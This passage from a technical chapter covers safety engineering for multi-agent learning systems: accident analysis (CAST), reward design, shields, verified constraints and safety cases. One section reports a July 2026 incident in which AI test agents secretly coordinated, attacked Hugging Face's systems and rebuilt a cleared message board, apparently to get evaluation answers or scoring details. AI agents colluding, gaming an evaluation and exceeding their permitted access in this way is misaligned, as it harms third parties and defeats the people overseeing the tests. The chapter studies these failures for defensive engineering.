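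In and colleagues conclude that language models scored poorly in earlier work largely because only one answer was accepted as correct. They let models answer several times, ranked the steps by how often the models named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On logs from the handmade team, the best model scored 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings scored 0.13. This is well above chance but far from agreement, so accepting only one answer explains only part of the poor scores.

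The doorway shows two further limits of the single label. First, Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that agents take turns, so the earliest decisive error belongs to one agent. But the two robots decide to cross at the same step, and correcting either decision prevents the deadlock, so the definition cannot choose between them. Second, the definition assumes that later actions are adjusted to be correct after the error is fixed. A replay with trained policies does not make that adjustment, so the other robot may respond to a sensible correction by blocking the door somewhere else.

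Other benchmarks relax these rules. *POIROT* (2026) includes test cases from a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system in which several agents may be at fault, and an answer is correct only if it names exactly the agents at fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for any change that works when the run is repeated, whether or not it addresses the earliest cause. Engineers repairing a system will often prefer the *ReplayRCA* standard, because the earliest cause may be something nobody can change, such as the flow of orders in a trading system.

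### Asking why each control failed

Leveson has a more basic objection to naming one root cause. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the point where an investigation stops is partly arbitrary. Investigators may stop at a familiar event, at one they know how to prevent, or at one that doesn't embarrass anyone important. At the doorway, they could blame the robot that failed to yield, the engineer who left out an observation, or the manager who approved the robots without a joint test. All three contributed, so addressing only one would leave the other problems in place.

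Investigators use Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), Leveson's method for analysing accidents, to find out why the whole set of controls did not prevent a loss. CAST uses the same accident model as STPA but starts from an accident that has happened. The investigators first collect the facts and identify the hazard and the constraint that was violated. They draw the control structure as it existed at the time. For each controller, they establish what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right given its information and circumstances. They then look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or gradual changes in how people worked. Finally, they recommend improvements and arrange to check that these are working.

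The table applies the central step to a warehouse where the doorway robots have blocked an exit. This illustrative example assumes that the site has a supervisor and robots from two vendors.

| Controller | Responsibility | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's policy | Give way when the other robot is crossing | It kept moving forward | It had no information about the other robot, and the direct route earned the most reward |
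| Training team | Prepare the robots to share the door | It ended training after good solo tests | It saw only solo results |
| Site supervisor | Clear a blockage | The supervisor did not act for several minutes | No alarm reported the blockage |
| Warehouse management | Make sure that somebody tests the robots together | It accepted each vendor's scores | Each contract covered only that vendor's robots |

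Asking why an action seemed right at the time guards against hindsight bias. Based on the solo scores, the training team had no reason to expect a problem, even though a joint test looks like an obvious precaution after the accident. For a learned policy, the equivalent question is why training favoured the action, and answering it means examining the reward, the observations and the training partners.

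CAST does not measure how much each weakness contributed, but replays can test some of its findings. If the investigators believe the missing observation mattered, the engineers can add it, retrain and count deadlocks. Simulating the two robots, however, will not explain why the contracts left nobody responsible for a joint test.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

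The records establish that the agents coordinated. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes written reasoning in which agents justified continuing by pointing to what their peers were doing, and cases in which agents used methods their peers had shared. This is direct evidence that information passed between agents and made the group more capable, but weaker evidence that the group caused its members to misbehave. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the peers' example may have served as an excuse for something an agent would have tried anyway.

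A counterfactual test could separate these explanations. Investigators would run the same agents on the same tasks in a sealed environment, with and without messages from other agents, and compare how many began an attack. The mixed run from the work on agent-specific effects would also show how much of one agent's influence on the outcome passed through the agents that copied it.

Accounts of the motive differ. Anderson says the group's goal was to obtain the answers to the evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because securing the answers better would do little to discourage agents trying to learn how they would be scored. Both accounts rely at least partly on what the agents wrote, and the reason an agent gives in writing may not be what produced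 its action.

OpenAI believes that training agents to work as assistants to a coordinating agent made them more ready to defer to others, but Anderson's account includes no published test of this hypothesis. Testing it would require training comparable agents without that experience. A CAST analysis would also examine the people and procedures around the agents. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. It also cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. Investigators would have to ask why each of those decisions seemed reasonable at the time, and what information would have led someone to stop the test.

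## Changing rewards, observations and constraints to correct a deviation

An engineer who knows why the doorway robots deadlock usually has several remedies. Safety engineers prefer to remove the hazard from the design, for example by adding a second door so that each doorway can be one-way. If that is impossible or too expensive, they constrain the system's behaviour to keep it out of the hazardous state. Detection and response come last, because they start only after the hazard has occurred and depend on somebody or something acting in time.

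When agents learn, the system's design also includes each agent's reward, observations and training partners. Engineers can change these to fix a deadlock that they have traced to a missing observation or a badly chosen reward. They can use constraints for hazards that they can define exactly but that training makes rarer without eliminating. Detection and response are suited to causes that no training can remove, such as an agent's battery going flat in the doorway.

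Any of these remedies can create a new hazard. Two one-way doors may make the robots' routes cross at a new place, a constraint may leave a robot with no permitted move, and people may start to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

### Adding an observation

At the doorway, each robot needs to observe the other's position and train with a partner, since either change alone may achieve nothing. Robots trained this way can take turns, but they depend on a radio link that the original robots did not need. If the last reading shows robot 2 in the doorway and the link then fails, robot 1 may wait indefinitely. The engineer can add the age of each reading to the observation and include link failures in training, so that the robots can learn to treat old readings differently. A light barrier at the door would remove the need for radio, but a dirty lens could make a free doorway look occupied.

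### Difference rewards

Suppose two robots each choose one of two coins, and the team's result $G$ is the number of different coins they collect. A difference reward credits each robot with the team's result minus the result without that robot. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

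where $z$ describes the states or actions of all the robots and $z_{-i}$ leaves out robot $i$.

| Choice | Team result | Result without robot 1 | Difference reward for each robot | Reward for reaching any coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different coins | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that receives a reward of 1 for reaching any coin has no reason to avoid its partner's coin. Rewarding both robots for the team result would distinguish taking its own coin from taking its partner's, but a shared reward is noisy, especially in a large team. The difference reward removes much of this noise.

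A difference reward also penalises the deadlock. Let $G$ be the number of robots that arrive. In a deadlock $G$ is 0, but it would be 1 without robot 1, so robot 1 receives 0 − 1 = −1. If robot 1 gives way and both robots arrive, it receives 2 − 1 = 1.

The result depends on what "without robot 1" means. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a version that replaces the agent's action with a default action, and warns that choosing the default can be problematic. If the default at the doorway is to stand still, robot 1 still blocks the door, so $G$ is 0 in both cases and the penalty disappears.

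Removing an agent completely causes a different problem, because the other agents may never have trained without it. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) calculates difference rewards by deleting one agent's contribution and having another agent rewrite the report. The difference then partly measures how well the second agent handles unfamiliar, incomplete input.

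In a real building, nobody can repeat the same moment without robot 1, so counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) use a learned critic to predict returns. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) explains that COMA takes the predicted return of the agent's chosen action and subtracts the average prediction for all the agent's actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each. The wildfire benchmark doesn't need these predictions because it can replay a step without the agent's firefighting. It replays only that single step, but the learning algorithm adds later rewards to each action's return, so an agent's move towards the fire still gets credit for the firefighting that follows.

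Calculating the difference one step at a time can also hide lasting damage. Suppose robot 1 knocks over a rack at step 5, and robot 2 misses a delivery at step 20 as a result. Removing robot 1 from the calculation at step 20 does not put the rack back, so $G(z)$ and $G(z_{-i})$ are both one delivery lower and robot 1's reward stays the same.

Devlin and colleagues tested difference rewards on 100 agents choosing among five sections of a beach. A section with $x$ agents adds $xe^{-x/7}$ to the team's total, and this contribution is highest with seven agents. An even spread of 20 agents per section gives a total of about 5.7. The best possible total is about 10.3, which the team gets by placing seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth.

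If an agent in that crowd were rewarded with its own section's value, it would leave, because its reward would rise from almost zero to about 2.55 if it became the eighth agent in another section. With the difference reward, the agent stays, because moving would lower its reward from about −0.0003 to −0.024. In the single-step version of the test, agents with difference rewards did better than agents rewarded with the team result, and agents with local rewards did worst.

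But the same formula in a warehouse would put 72 robots in an aisle meant for seven. Difference rewards help agents improve the global objective the designer wrote, so they cannot correct for something it omits, such as the danger of overcrowding.

Difference rewards do not always perform best either. In a second test, four agents moved around a grid to observe four points, and only the best observation of each point counted. Local rewards did as well as difference rewards on a 10 × 10 grid, and significantly better on a 100 × 100 grid where 5% of moves failed.

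### Potential-based reward shaping

Sometimes the reward is right, but the agents rarely earn it during training and so learn slowly or badly. Designers then add extra rewards as hints, which is called reward shaping. Devlin and colleagues recall an agent that received a bonus for every moment it kept a bicycle balanced. It learned to ride in circles instead of going to its destination.

Potential-based shaping prevents agents from profiting from such loops. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is higher the more desirable the state seems. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

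$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose two neighbouring squares have potentials of 0 and 5, and γ is 0.9. Moving from the first to the second gives a reward of 4.5. Moving back gives −5 one step later, which is discounted to −4.5, so the round trip gives a total reward of zero.

Over a run of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

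If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the agent's return only by subtracting $\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the agent does. Devlin and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero at the end of every run. Otherwise, a robot could earn extra reward by running out of time on a square with a high potential.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this result to groups. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve its own return by changing only its own policy. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes all of an agent's possible returns by the same amount, so its best policy stays the same. This is true for every agent, so the game keeps the same equilibria however many agents receive shaping.

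Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is. These estimates affect what the agent tries first, which changes what its partners experience and learn.

They demonstrated this with a small game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents earn 10 for choosing the same action and lose 10 for choosing different ones. A good potential encouraged matching choices, and a bad one encouraged mismatches. A third set of agents received fixed bonuses that were not potential-based, 10 for taking the risk and 30 for a mismatch. The table shows the total rewards without a starting-state bonus, which does not affect the comparison.

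| Outcome | No shaping | Either potential | Fixed bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching choices | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe option | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Mismatch | −10 | −15 | 30 |

Both potentials lower the reward for every outcome by 5 and leave the ranking unchanged, but the fixed bonuses make a mismatch the most rewarding outcome. Agents learned to match 72% of the time without shaping, 100% with the good potential and 0% with the bad one. With the bad potential, they settled on the safe option, which is also an equilibrium. With the fixed bonuses, they learned the mismatch.

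The bad potential also sped up training. Agents settled after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping, so a team that judged the change by learning speed would have kept it.

Potential-based shaping suits a group that has a safe equilibrium but often fails to learn it. It cannot fix a reward that leaves out part of the global specification. For example, if neither robot loses reward by crossing a walkway where people work, no potential can make crossing the worse choice.

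Devlin and colleagues combined potentials with difference rewards. In the beach problem, agents given both learned up to 23.8 times as fast as agents given difference rewards alone. On the large grid, the combination improved the final result by 196%. However, difference rewards can change a game's equilibria, and adding a potential does not restore the original ones. When preserving the original equilibria matters, Devlin and colleagues recommend using $G(z_{-i})$ as the potential, which preserves them and needs no hand-made hints.

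### Learning individual rewards from global preferences

Sometimes people can say which of two runs went better but cannot write a reward for each step. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), which turns such comparisons into individual rewards.

A program first compares two complete runs by a global measure, such as how equally the agents shared a resource. A neural network then learns to predict a reward from one agent's observation and action. Its predictions should add up to a higher total for the better run. If the totals for runs $x$ and $y$ are $s_x$ and $s_y$, the model's probability that $x$ is better is

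$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}.$$

Totals of 12 and 10 give a probability of about 88%. If the program actually ranked $y$ above $x$, training adjusts the network to raise the total for $y$ relative to $x$. Meanwhile, each agent learns from the predicted rewards for its own observations and actions, so it doesn't need the global measure.

Caftory and colleagues tried two versions. Joint-Episode compares the combined records of all agents. Local-Trajectory compares the records of single agents but labels each record by the group's result, so a careful agent gets a bad label when its group does badly.

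Both versions of MARP, Joint-Episode and Local-Trajectory, were tested in the Harvest Game, where five agents pick apples that grow back at a rate that depends on how many other apples are nearby. Agents can also remove each other from the game for a while. Agents that were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and rewarded for each apple they picked took too many and never recovered. Both versions of MARP led to stable cooperation. With Joint-Episode, the network learned to give a lower reward for picking an isolated apple. With Local-Trajectory, it did not clearly distinguish isolated apples from others, but neither version led to consistently better behaviour.

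The choice of global measure mattered more. When Local-Trajectory optimised only efficiency, equality steadily declined. Optimising the product of efficiency and equality kept equality high in both versions without reducing efficiency.

Caftory and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The main results come from five runs in one environment, with similar agents and an exact formula in place of human judgement. The agents in the PPO comparison were rewarded only for their own apples, so the comparison does not show whether MARP is better than giving every agent the global measure as a shared reward.

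Judging whole runs makes it hard to assign credit for short or rare actions with large effects, which is MARP's biggest limitation for safety. A one-second near miss barely changes the efficiency of an hour's work. MARP therefore seems better suited to persistent problems, such as one robot always chasing another, than to rare collisions.

### Cost limits during training

Constrained training keeps the task reward separate from a cost, such as the time the doorway stays blocked. The agents maximise their expected return $J$ while keeping the expected cost $C$ below a limit $d$. A common approach combines the two in one expression:

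$$J - \lambda(C-d)$$

The algorithm raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ while blocked time is over the limit and lowers it when blocked time is under the limit. The engineer therefore chooses a limit in seconds instead of guessing how many points to deduct for each blocked second.

The limit usually applies to an average. If one trip in 100 blocks the door for 100 seconds and the rest do not block it, the average is only one second per trip. To enforce the ten-second rule, the engineer should set the cost to 1 for any trip that blocks the door for more than ten seconds and 0 for any other trip. The average cost is then the proportion of trips that break the rule.

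*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested CA-MAMBA on simulated running robots whose joints were divided among several agents. The agents incurred a cost when the robot exceeded a speed threshold. In one task, two agents controlled three joints each, with a tight cost limit of 5. CA-MAMBA reached an average cost of 4.6 and a reward of 1,481 after one million interactions. Two established methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, reached rewards of 1,317 and 1,138 after ten million.

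The costs sometimes rose during training. In a test on another robot, the average cost was within its limit early on, exceeded it between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions, then fell below it again. A team must therefore test the exact policy it releases. It should also report violations separately from the score, because a combined score can improve when the robots become faster, even if they also become less safe. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) does this by measuring a violation rate in new runs.

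### Shields that block actions

A shield removes or replaces unsafe actions among an agent's options, both in training and in use. Shielding is difficult when an action is unsafe only in combination with another agent's action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example that matches the doorway, in which each agent chooses 0 or 1 and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait", a shield that considers each robot separately must forbid both from entering, because the other might enter too. This prevents collisions, but it also prevents either robot from getting through.

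Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts, in which each agent's shield enforces a promise that the others can rely on. If robot 2 promises to wait, robot 1 may enter. A program checks that the promises together imply the global safety rule. It then looks for a set of states in which every robot has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions keeps the robots in the set. If the robots start in this set, each can choose any of its permitted actions without breaking the rule. During training, a selection algorithm tries different certified contracts and favours those with a high team reward.

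In one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third goes through. The third agent's shield can let it cross only if the other two are guaranteed to stay on their plates. Otherwise, the shield has to keep it away from the doors.

The guarantee holds only if the finite model behind it is exact for the shield's purposes, each agent can work out its permitted actions from its own information, and contracts change only between runs. A warehouse that operates around the clock would therefore have to bring its robots to an approved starting state before switching contracts.

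A certified contract also does not guarantee that the robots will finish their work. In the logic that Adalat and colleagues use, a contract can require robot 2 to wait until robot 1 finishes. If robot 1 breaks down, robot 2 still satisfies the contract by waiting forever, so the engineer needs a separate time limit for that case.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields usually assume the dynamics of everything relevant to safety are known exactly, which is rarely realistic. Their single-agent shield works with sets of possible probabilities instead, so an engineer could specify, for example, that wheels slip on 1% to 4% of moves. A multi-agent version would also have to account for what the other agents might do.

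Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how shields affect robots that cannot communicate. The robots in the table moved on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, choosing at random from the actions their shields allowed. A shield fails when it cannot find an action guaranteed to be safe.

| Robots and viewing distance | Shield | Collisions | Shield failures | All robots arrive |
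|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| Two, two squares | Strict | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Two, two squares | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Two, no surrounding squares | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| Three, one square | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Three, two squares | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The strict shield prevented collisions largely by keeping robots in place, so an engineer who counted only collisions would have approved robots that almost never finished their work. The permissive shield did much better, but only when the robots could observe enough of their surroundings. A shield can therefore need the same observation whose absence caused the original deviation. The team also has to decide what a robot does when its shield fails, since a robot that stops in the doorway would block the others.

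Yang and Yoshida also trained agents on a 3 × 3 grid. A penalty in the reward made collisions rarer, while the shields prevented them throughout training. But in all these tests, a collision meant that two robots ended a move in the same square. Two robots that swapped squares would count as safe, although real robots trading places in a doorway would run into each other.

### Assured MARL

Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, developed assured multi-agent reinforcement learning (AMARL), which uses a simplified model of the agents' task to limit what they may learn. The engineer analyses the task and its risks, then builds the model, which might treat a whole room as one state. A program calculates how likely each plan is to meet the requirements. The agents then train in the detailed environment but must stay within an approved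 plan.

Suppose each trip through a radioactive corridor has a 2% chance of damaging a robot, and the team accepts a total risk of 5%. Six trips give a risk of 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, while three give about 6% and two give about 4%. The verified constraint would therefore allow at most two trips, and the robots would learn the details of their routes within that limit.

Riley evaluated the method and two extensions in simulated navigation tasks:

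| Case study | Agents | Task | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation patrol | Two identical robots on two maps, three different ones on a third | Visit patrol points three times | Areas of high radiation |
| Infiltration | Three identical agents | Collect flags from nine rooms | Surveillance cameras |
| Search and rescue | Two agents | Reach several objectives | Unstable ground in doorways |

The patrol experiments measured battery use and risk, and compared agents with and without the constraints. Riley also tried different learning algorithms, including deep reinforcement learning for the infiltration task. Riley reports that AMARL produced policies that met strict safety and functional requirements and were Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative in the model could improve one objective without worsening another.

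Several of the experiments used five training runs. Success in all five runs is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the assurance has to come mainly from the verification.

That verification covers only what the abstract model contains. A model that records which room each robot is in, and moves robots between rooms in a single step, has no state for two robots stuck in a doorway. A plan that sends both through the same door at once could therefore pass verification. The figures in the model can also be wrong. If the corridor's true risk is 5% per trip, two trips give a risk of almost 10%, even if the robots follow the approved plan.

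Riley's extensions deal with part of this problem. When engineers correct an inaccurate model, one extension reuses what the agents have already learned, which shortens retraining. The other monitors the environment for changes and adapts the constraints to them.

### Responding to a blockage

If the robots block each other despite these measures, an alarm can call the supervisor after ten seconds. The robots could also back out automatically, but two robots with the same rule may back out together, return together and block the door again. Random waiting times make this less likely. If each robot waits a random whole number of seconds from one to five, both choose the same time in 20% of attempts. If only equal waiting times cause another blockage, the chance of three more blockages in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Backing out also adds hazards, since a robot may hit a person or a third robot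 behind it.

### Repeating the hazard analysis

A remedy is a local design choice, just like the one it corrects, so the team has to repeat the hazard analysis after each change. It can start with the parts the change affects most directly:

| Change | What to repeat first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New reward | Apply the guide words to the reward and check the policies in joint runs | Robots earn the reward without doing the intended work |
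| New observation | Analyse sensor faults and test late or missing readings | A robot waits for a partner that has already left |
| Cost limit | Check the longest blockages as well as the average | Rare but severe blockages stay within the limit |
| Shield or contract | Examine combinations of permitted actions | Both robots wait forever, or one has no permitted action |
| Verified plan | Compare the abstract model with the building | The plan sends too many robots through one door |
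| Automatic response | Review the control structure and test repeated failures | The response creates a second blockage |

The team should then replay the runs that failed before the change to check whether the remedy fixes the known deviation. It should also search for new failures, because a remedy can work in the old cases without helping in others.

Rare side effects need particular attention because tests can easily miss them. Suppose a remedy eliminates a deadlock that occurred in 2% of runs but introduces a collision in 0.1%. A test of 300 new runs has a 74% chance of containing no collision, so the remedy would probably look like a success. Even if the team finds the collision, it can't decide whether to keep the remedy by comparing the two percentages, because a collision at speed may injure someone while most deadlocks only delay a delivery.

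Remedies can also interact. Agents that train behind a shield may never experience a collision and so never learn to avoid one. Loosening the shield later to speed up deliveries then exposes behaviour that the earlier tests could not reveal. The team therefore has to retest the policies and the shield together, including runs in which the shield fails.

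## Building the safety argument and monitoring the system in use

After the engineers correct the deadlock and repeat their tests, someone has to decide whether the two robots may start work. A safety case supports this decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Test reports alone are not enough, because a report of 3,000 clean runs does not show which hazards the runs covered or whether the simulated doorway resembles the real one.

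### From a claim about the whole to evidence about the agents

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, set out a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing such arguments. The diagram starts with a claim about the whole system, gives the context in which the claim holds, and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. A diamond marks a claim that still needs work. A safety case for the doorway could contain these parts:

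| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The two robots are acceptably safe when they share the doorway | All the claims below |
| Context | This floor plan, these two policy versions, this timetable | Site records |
| Claim about the pair | Fewer than 1 crossing in 1,000 blocks the doorway for more than ten seconds | Random joint runs |
| Claim about the simulator | Simulated blockages occur about as often as real ones | Replays of recorded trips |
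| Claim about the response | The supervisor learns of a blockage and can clear it | Alarm drills on site |
| Claims about each robot | Each robot reaches its target when it is alone | Solo tests |

If a supplier could prove that its robot always meets its local specification, that would establish the claim in the last row. The top claim would also need proof that the local specifications together imply the global one, which they do not at the original doorway. Evidence for this connecting claim has to come from joint runs or from an analysis of the pair, such as the program that checks whether the robots' contracts together imply the safety rule.

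### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

The University of York's guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) describes how to build a safety case while developing a component that learns from labelled examples. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to robot swarms, where the difficulty comes from emergent behaviour and not necessarily from learning. Its example is a swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 attendees.

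| Stage | What the team does | In the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the swarm and its surroundings, and sets safety requirements for the swarm as a whole | Robots must not block critical paths |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable limits for normal operation, faults and the worst case | Limits on collisions and on robots standing still |
| 3. Data management | Decides what each robot can know and which conditions the tests must cover | Robots exchange data only within 5 metres, and tests include communication faults |
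| 4. Modelling the behaviour | Designs individual behaviour that should produce the intended group behaviour | A lower top speed limits the number of hard collisions |
| 5. Verification | Checks the behaviour against the limits | A probabilistic model for time spent standing still, simulation or physical tests for broken wheels |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the real swarm and records where it may differ from the simulation | Trials in a storage area away from emergency routes, with a way to shut down every robot |

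The limits from the second stage are the most useful part for other teams because they describe the group and do not depend on how the robots choose their actions:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one at over 0.5 m/s in a day of faultless operation, and fewer than two in a day with faults |
| Standing still | Fewer than 10% of the robots stationary outside the delivery site at a given time, where "stationary" means no movement for more than ten seconds |
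| Longest stop | Every robot outside the delivery site moves at least every 100 seconds |
| Speed near people | Below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of an attendee, and below 0.5 m/s within 2 metres of a trained worker |
| Supervision | A trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots, and fewer than five robots ask for help at once |

The 10% limit would detect the doorway deadlock without anyone having to diagnose its cause, because just over ten seconds after the two robots meet, 100% of the fleet counts as stationary. In a fleet of 50, however, the same two robots are only 4%. If all the other robots keep moving, the limit detects a single deadlock only in fleets of up to 20. The 100-second limit works for any fleet size but is much slower. At one step per second, the original 30-step run would have ended before that limit applied. A warehouse therefore needs a limit for each doorway as well as for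 the fleet. It should also measure how long each doorway goes without a robot passing through, because two robots that keep backing out and returning never count as stationary.

The collision limits also need some work. Collision counts are whole numbers, so "fewer than one" means none. A related requirement allows hard collisions to increase by less than 0.1% when communication fails in 10% of the swarm, but a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Even if the team averaged over many days and started from one collision every two days, a 0.1% increase would be one extra collision in 2,000 days, which is far too rare to measure. An absolute limit, like the one for a day with faults, is easier to check.

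Abeywickrama and colleagues had an expert in safety-critical systems review the requirements, and they tested all but one in the 3D simulator Gazebo. The untested requirement was that the swarm should operate only where people carry devices that show the robots their location. These checks assessed whether the limits were suitable, a step that comes before verifying a finished swarm in the fifth stage. The published account includes no figures from the simulations.

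The simulation reproduced a 4 by 4 metre laboratory. With an attendee in the middle, even the corners would be only 2.8 metres away, so every robot would have to stay below 0.25 m/s. The room is therefore too small to test whether robots approaching that attendee at normal speed slow down in time. Abeywickrama and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet produced a worked example of the whole process.

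### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages but changes the work in several of them. A team training an image classifier can define which individual errors are acceptable, but a reinforcement learning agent needs requirements on whole sequences of actions, because a single action may be harmless or dangerous depending on what follows.

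The largest change is in data management. The agent generates its own data as it acts, so the team writes plans instead of collecting datasets. A training plan covers the simulator and the situations the agent will meet, and an internal test plan describes how the developers will evaluate the trained agent. A separate team writes a verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they cannot tune the agent to pass it. The developers also record the reward function in a log. After deployment, the team records the sequence of states before a failure as well as the failed output.

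Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the process with a simulated vehicle that has to deliver goods before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. A HAZOP found that a total of about 20 time steps in these zones could put the goods at substantial risk. The vehicle therefore had to spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, and collide in no more than 10%.

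| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 missions starting close to the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, with probabilities from 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the verification team started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It then failed to meet the limits for reaching the goal and for unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues did not clear it for deployment and advised returning to the third stage. The developers' random missions had not revealed this weakness, which is good evidence for having a separate verification team.

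The evidence for the passes is weaker than it looks. With 1,000 missions, a success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. Likewise, the 57.6% from 250 missions does not prove the true rate is below 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the table gives averages, and the average could be 16 even if 40% of missions spent 40 steps in unsafe zones. The collision figure in the first row also contains an error, since 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number.

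Model checking adds little independent support here because its probabilities come from simulated missions with the same policy. It also depends on translating the requirements correctly into formulas. The printed formulas swap the states for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the vehicle would have to crash in at least 60% of missions to pass. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense only with the states switched back. Even so, a reviewer of a safety case should check every formula against the written requirement it represents.

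### Adapting the two processes to a jointly trained team

AERoS covers groups but not individual robots that learn, and AMLAS-RL covers learning but only for one agent. A team of agents that trained together would need parts of both:

| Task | Where to start | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | AERoS's limits for the whole swarm | Limits for each shared doorway |
| Planning the training | AMLAS-RL's training plan | Which agents learn together, in what order and with which partners |
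| Recording the design | AMLAS-RL's log of the reward | Every agent's reward, with a check of the rewards together against the global specification |
| Planning the verification | AMLAS-RL's hidden plan | Partner policies that the developers have not seen |
| Testing faults | AERoS's tests with faults in part of the swarm | Partners with outdated policies |
| Recording failures | AMLAS-RL's sequences of states | Records from all agents on one clock |

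Requirements for a single agent do not carry over to a group unchanged. If ten vehicles each reach their goal in 60% of missions, independently of one another, all ten succeed in only 0.6% of missions. In the developers' test, about 32% of missions ended neither at the goal nor in a collision, which means the vehicle ran out of energy. Running out of energy may be acceptable for a lone vehicle on open ground, but in a group, a vehicle that stops in a doorway blocks all the others.

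Even a combined process would leave important claims unsupported. Neither study shows that joint training can produce a team that meets such limits, that a second training run would produce an equally safe team, or that a tested team stays safe with partners not included in the tests. Assured MARL can support a claim about the agents' overall plan, but only to the extent that its abstract model accurately represents the site.

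### What to monitor

A safety case contains predictions about traffic, partners and equipment, and monitoring shows whether they hold. Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already occurred, from leading indicators, which warn that a system is moving towards an unsafe state. At the doorway, an injury is a lagging indicator, and a rise in blockages lasting five to ten seconds is a leading one because those blockages are within the limit but close to it.

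Suppose such delays affected 1% of crossings in the tests, and the robots make 2,000 crossings a week. The team should expect about 20 delays a week, but the number will vary by chance. If the delays are independent, an alarm set at 34 or more delays a week would give a false alarm only about once in seven years. If the true rate doubled, it would go off in about 85% of weeks. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms, so the team should choose the threshold according to how much harm a late response could cause.

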